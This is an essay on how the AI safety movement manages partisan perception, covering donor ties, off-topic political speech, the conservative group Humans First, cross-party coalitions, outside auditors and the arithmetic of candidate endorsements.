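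A few weeks is too short a time to judge whether defending effective altruism on television worked, though conservative writers were still attacking it in late November. A stronger objection is that most Americans had probably never heard of the movement, so defending it introduces them to the association. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature* lost the most trust among people who hadn't expected its endorsement. That is a reason to disclose ties to people who would want to know, such as an official reading a group's advice, without advertising them to everyone else. For example, when Transformer mentions that Coefficient Giving has funded a group it is writing about, it adds that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

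### Silence on other causes

Some AI safety advocates argue that the field shouldn't take up a second cause. They compare it to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. If she testified to Congress and raised money to deflect it, but also posted constantly about zoning reform, people would start to wonder how seriously she took the asteroid, even if her views on zoning were right. These advocates accept that the field has to engage in politics, since it wants governments to license models, control exports and sign treaties. They would have it avoid only the political issues it doesn't need to address, such as immigration or the Middle East.

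An off-topic political opinion can put off half the audience, and opponents can use it against colleagues who never shared it. It can also make allies uncomfortable. In a public conversation with Bernie Sanders, Geoffrey Hinton used the invasion of the Capitol as an example of how much a person can achieve just by talking. Sanders almost certainly agreed, but he paused and changed the subject.

ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, sticks closely to that subject. More than 100 British politicians have signed its statement on extinction risk. Nobody knows how many would have signed if its staff had also campaigned about Gaza, but the experiments suggest that staying on topic protects credibility. Scientists lost credibility by posting about divisive issues, while a climate scientist lost none by calling for most climate policies.

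People may still guess at researchers' politics when researchers don't discuss them. Effective altruists lean left, so a listener may assume that a researcher from Berkeley does too, even if she never mentions abortion. Experts who present themselves as neutral can also be trusted less than those who admit their views. In 2020, some American health experts warned against large gatherings but made an exception for protests they sympathised with. They might have kept more trust by stating the health risk, then saying separately that they thought the cause justified it.

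In practice, researchers can control what they post but not what else their donors fund. Coefficient Giving also funds campaigns for more housing and for farm animal welfare. The September memo could mock effective altruists over shrimp even though no AI researcher had mentioned shrimp. Dustin Moskovitz's decision to fund fewer causes addressed this problem more directly than any rule about social media could, though at the expense of the groups he dropped.

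### A separate pitch to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued against superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people attended, including senators and administration staff. Miller had noticed that the risk of extinction leaves many listeners unmoved, so he covered it briefly and spent most of his talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared it to mass immigration, with machines crossing the country's "digital borders" and taking Americans' jobs, called it a false god, and asked for a worldwide shutdown.

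He thought the talk went well, and conservative media asked for interviews. But he won over that audience partly by attacking another. He described AI developers as liberal atheists from the Bay Area, which many AI safety researchers also are, and said rationalists were among the people who worship the machine. Accounts of the speech started an argument on LessWrong.

The Zika experiment suggests that such an appeal works on its intended audience and backfires on others. But each participant saw only one story about the virus, whereas in politics journalists can report a speech to both audiences within hours. An advocate who tells conservatives that AI threatens the Christian family should therefore expect progressives to hear it too.

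Humans First tried to keep AI risk nonpartisan by having different people speak to the left and the right. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and the centre lent it money. It had a left wing under the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy, and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the January 6 riot. In April, a month after its public launch, Humans First became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. She said that her people and McCoy's would never agree about Trump, and that a movement's members have to trust its leaders. Criticism from allies of Trump, who distrusts groups friendly with Democrats, also seems to have contributed to the change.

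The split did not satisfy the critics, who already suspected Humans First of being a front for effective altruists. Kremer had not repaid the loan and would not say how large it was. Some free-market conservatives also came to see her as a dangerous radical. Joe Allen left the group, which he had helped conceive and had wanted to be nonpartisan.

Kremer's group has still reached people whom a Berkeley research institute could not. It organised a letter asking Trump to require safety tests before companies release their most powerful models. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steve Bannon, Miller and dozens of pastors and local activists among the signatories. The signatories compared the tests to existing controls on nuclear material and aircraft. A safety researcher would make much the same request, but in different language. According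 to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, the letter said that "America First" meant protecting "our people first".

By October the group wanted more than tests. Its "America First AI Policy" also called for export controls and visa restrictions, as Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Export controls on chips have supporters in both parties, but a progressive who wants models tested may refuse to sign anything alongside a group that campaigns for visa restrictions. The Center for AI Safety had helped create this conservative ally, but the group was independent enough to take up a second cause.

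### Broad coalitions

A coalition needs less agreement than a shared organisation, since its members only have to sign the same document. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report in The Verge, guests did not learn who else was coming until they arrived. The organisers left out AI companies, whose executives had attended the institute's best-known earlier conference, in 2017.

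*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of that meeting in March. Its supporters include Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, along with teachers, actors and Christian leaders. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck "fighting for the same thing".

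Support from both parties makes it hard to dismiss AI safety as one party's project, and it gives politicians some political protection when they raise the issue. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* describes a gathering in Washington on September 15, the day after Trump called AI fears a hoax. Chip Roy, a very conservative congressman from Texas, spoke just after the progressive Greg Casar. Roy told the audience that he disagreed with the president and that Republican friends had "scolded" him for raising the subject. He could support limits on AI while also being suspicious of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's motives and wondering whether AI executives who ask for regulation want a monopoly.

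The Inquirer points out that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Principles such as keeping humans in charge are broad enough for almost anyone to accept, but the members' priorities may diverge once they have to choose a bill. The commentator Anton Leicht warned in Transformer that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints could drop extinction risk from its demands. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

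McCoy replied that Congress will pass some legislation regardless, and that whoever turns up in large numbers will shape it. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so on its own it might never get onto the agenda. The essay *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* also argues that a populist movement is coming anyway, and that joining it will require some "ideological discomfort".

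*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, of which 40 went against the industry. This opposition has more political force than any group worried about extinction has ever had. But the voters were deciding about buildings near their homes, and a company that can't build in one county can train the same model in another.

### Scientists and auditors

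Some warnings get their weight from the people who give them rather than from a movement. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, had earned their reputations in ordinary computer science. Because two founders of modern AI shared the worry, it was harder to dismiss as a fad among effective altruists. But the statement's organiser, the Center for AI Safety, received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024. AI company heads also signed, which made it easier for critics to call the statement marketing.

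The International AI Safety Report is less tied to any movement. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit in Britain, and about 30 of them nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio chairs the work, and his team summarises the evidence without recommending policies. A legislator who distrusts effective altruists can cite it without citing them. However, Americans divided by party over climate change even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has summarised the science for governments since 1988. An authoritative report can establish what experts think, but it won't stop people from treating views on the subject as a test of political loyalty.

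In 2026, Trump's allies proposed that large consulting and audit firms, rather than nonprofits, should check AI companies. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language account of a Washington Post report, describes David Sacks's argument that professional auditors should do this work. He had already said that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture.

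An accounting firm has no history on LessWrong, so its approval might reassure people whom METR's would not. But the firm would also have a reason to please its clients, since a company that pays its own auditor can look for a more lenient one. Few accountants can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Firms could hire people who can, but many of those people come from AI safety groups. Trump's allies would then be relying on the same experts under an accounting firm's name, which might be acceptable to everyone.

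### Violence and shared platforms

Rules against violence are the easiest of these strategies to defend. PauseAI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home, and the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman over violent language. The experiments on protest show that extreme tactics can reduce support for a cause, so there is a practical reason for these rules as well as a moral one.

Condemning an attack can't undo a group's association with it, and repeated condemnations may remind people of the connection. Organisers also argue that silence about the danger from AI wouldn't prevent violence. Someone frightened and angry may be less likely to act alone if he has a march to attend or a representative to call. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it for AI.

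Deciding whom to appear with is harder, because nearly every useful ally will offend someone. Before a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July 2026, progressives emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, that they were worried about Humans First's politics. She went ahead. On the day of the protest, a journalist told her about Kremer's part in January 6. Most of the protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name, but this doesn't show that Kremer's reputation did no harm, because anyone it put off would have stayed at home.

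A group could refuse partners who have promoted violence or deceived the public, and otherwise ignore their opinions. Under this rule, Bannon and Sanders could share a stage without either having to defend the other's views. The organisers of Manifest defended a similar rule, but a newspaper still ran a story linking the event to eugenics. Manifest was a social weekend, where an invitation looks like a sign of friendship. A joint letter or a hearing limits the association to one subject, so it is probably safer.

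### The case against neutrality

A field that avoids partisan subjects can end up not understanding them. Presidents and party leaders will probably affect AI policy more than any researcher will, but researchers who want to seem neutral have good reason not to publish assessments of what each leader would do. Critics of this habit within effective altruism point to early 2025, when the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid surprised many people in the movement, even though it had worked on global health for over a decade. When nobody senior discusses politics, newcomers may also assume it doesn't matter much.

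Organisations could privately commission analysis of how candidates would treat AI, but then outsiders couldn't correct it or build on it. Publishing a forecast of how two candidates would treat AI is different from recommending one of them, and economists publish similar forecasts about tax plans at every election. Readers will still look for a hidden preference, and they will think they have found it if the forecast clearly favours one candidate.

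A more discouraging argument is that AI would divide the parties whatever advocates did. Climate campaigners appealed to nearly universal concerns by talking about children and polar bears, but they also wanted carbon taxes and limits on drilling, which would have cost particular industries a great deal and resembled policies the left already wanted. AI companies have at least as much money at stake, and rules for big technology firms sound left-wing to many Republicans. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir has compared the field's obsession with safety to Marxism.

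In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, so it is late for advocates to try to keep AI out of the headlines. Some people favour that approach because Congress passes many bipartisan laws on subjects that voters ignore, but Transformer blames the field's years of closed-door work for much of the public's distrust. The quiet approach could still suit technical details, such as who may test a model and when. If the parties are bound to divide over AI eventually, delaying the division is still worthwhile, because a law that passes this year may survive it.

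Advising an administration behind the scenes can also make AI safety look partisan. The AI safety specialists who advised Joe Biden's administration offered technical help to whoever was in power, and the administration adopted some of their ideas by executive order. No Republican had to vote for the order, so none had a reason to defend it, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Some advocates think this episode did more to make AI safety look Democratic than anything researchers posted online. They add that the field gained little from the order, since it allowed a company to report alarming test results and release its model anyway.

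Others think the damage was superficial. Republican staff who met advocates in 2025 were often willing to discuss catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn Trump's position. His administration then kept the testing institute under a new name. Some advocates now support only proposals that have a sponsor from each party. This rule would have avoided the problem with Biden's order, but it lets either party block the field's work by declining to take part. That is a serious drawback if dangerous models are only a few years away.

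Some people also think AI safety should have joined the left. They argue that researchers with a left-wing suspicion of profit would not have gone to work for the companies now racing each other. The usual reply is that much of the left thinks AI is overhyped and doesn't work, which makes it an odd fit for people who fear AI will become too capable. The left does include Sanders and Casar, though, and opinions there could change quickly.

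### An endorsement

Suppose a Democrat running for Congress promises to sponsor a bill requiring tests of advanced models, and asks a well-known AI safety advocate for an endorsement. A nonpartisan advocate would decline, as she would if a Republican asked. She could still praise the bill, brief both candidates, and publish their answers to the same questions. If she runs an ordinary American charity, the law forbids the charity to support a candidate, though she may do so in her own name.

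A bipartisan advocate asked to endorse a Democrat who has made a promise about AI risk would agree, and then look for a Republican with a similar promise to endorse too. Public First Action does this on a large scale. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the group's links to three political committees: one that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats, and one that is bipartisan.

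In a hypothetical case, the endorsement raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, which adds 0.02 expected votes for the bill. Ten Republicans already in Congress each have a 30 percent chance of voting for it. If the endorsement makes the bill look slightly more Democratic and lowers each of those chances to 29 percent, the bill loses 0.1 expected votes, five times what it gained.

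If the advocate also endorses a Republican elsewhere, with the same effect on his chances, and this halves the damage, the bill gains 0.04 of a vote and loses 0.05, which is nearly even. If the Democrat is a gifted legislator who would bring five colleagues with her, her election is worth six votes, and endorsing her alone gains 0.12 of a vote and loses 0.1. If no Republican would ever vote for the bill, endorsing a Democrat loses it no votes, so neutrality has no purpose.

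By this reasoning, advocates should save endorsements for unusually effective candidates whose opponents would vote the other way. Alex Bores met only the first condition, since Micah Lasher, who beat him, also supported AI safety. Electing Bores would have given AI safety a champion instead of a supporter, a difference that may be large but would not have added a vote.

Bipartisan endorsements also depend on finding enough good candidates in both parties. An advocate who insists on endorsing equal numbers from each may have to back a Republican whose promise is vague. Opponents will call the balance fake in any case. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claims that effective altruists hire a few Republican lobbyists as "cover" for an agenda that remains Democratic, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Donations to both parties can also make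 real cooperation look bought. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* notes that Anthropic is the top contributor to Republican Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second-largest to Democrat Ted Lieu's.

Whether an advocate should endorse a candidate also depends on her job. If she tests models for the government, people rely on her to be impartial, as they did on *Nature*, and she should probably decline, whatever the estimated effect on votes. A campaign group has less of a reputation for impartiality to lose, so it could give the endorsement instead. But if one donor funds both her and the group, the candidate's opponents will soon point that out.
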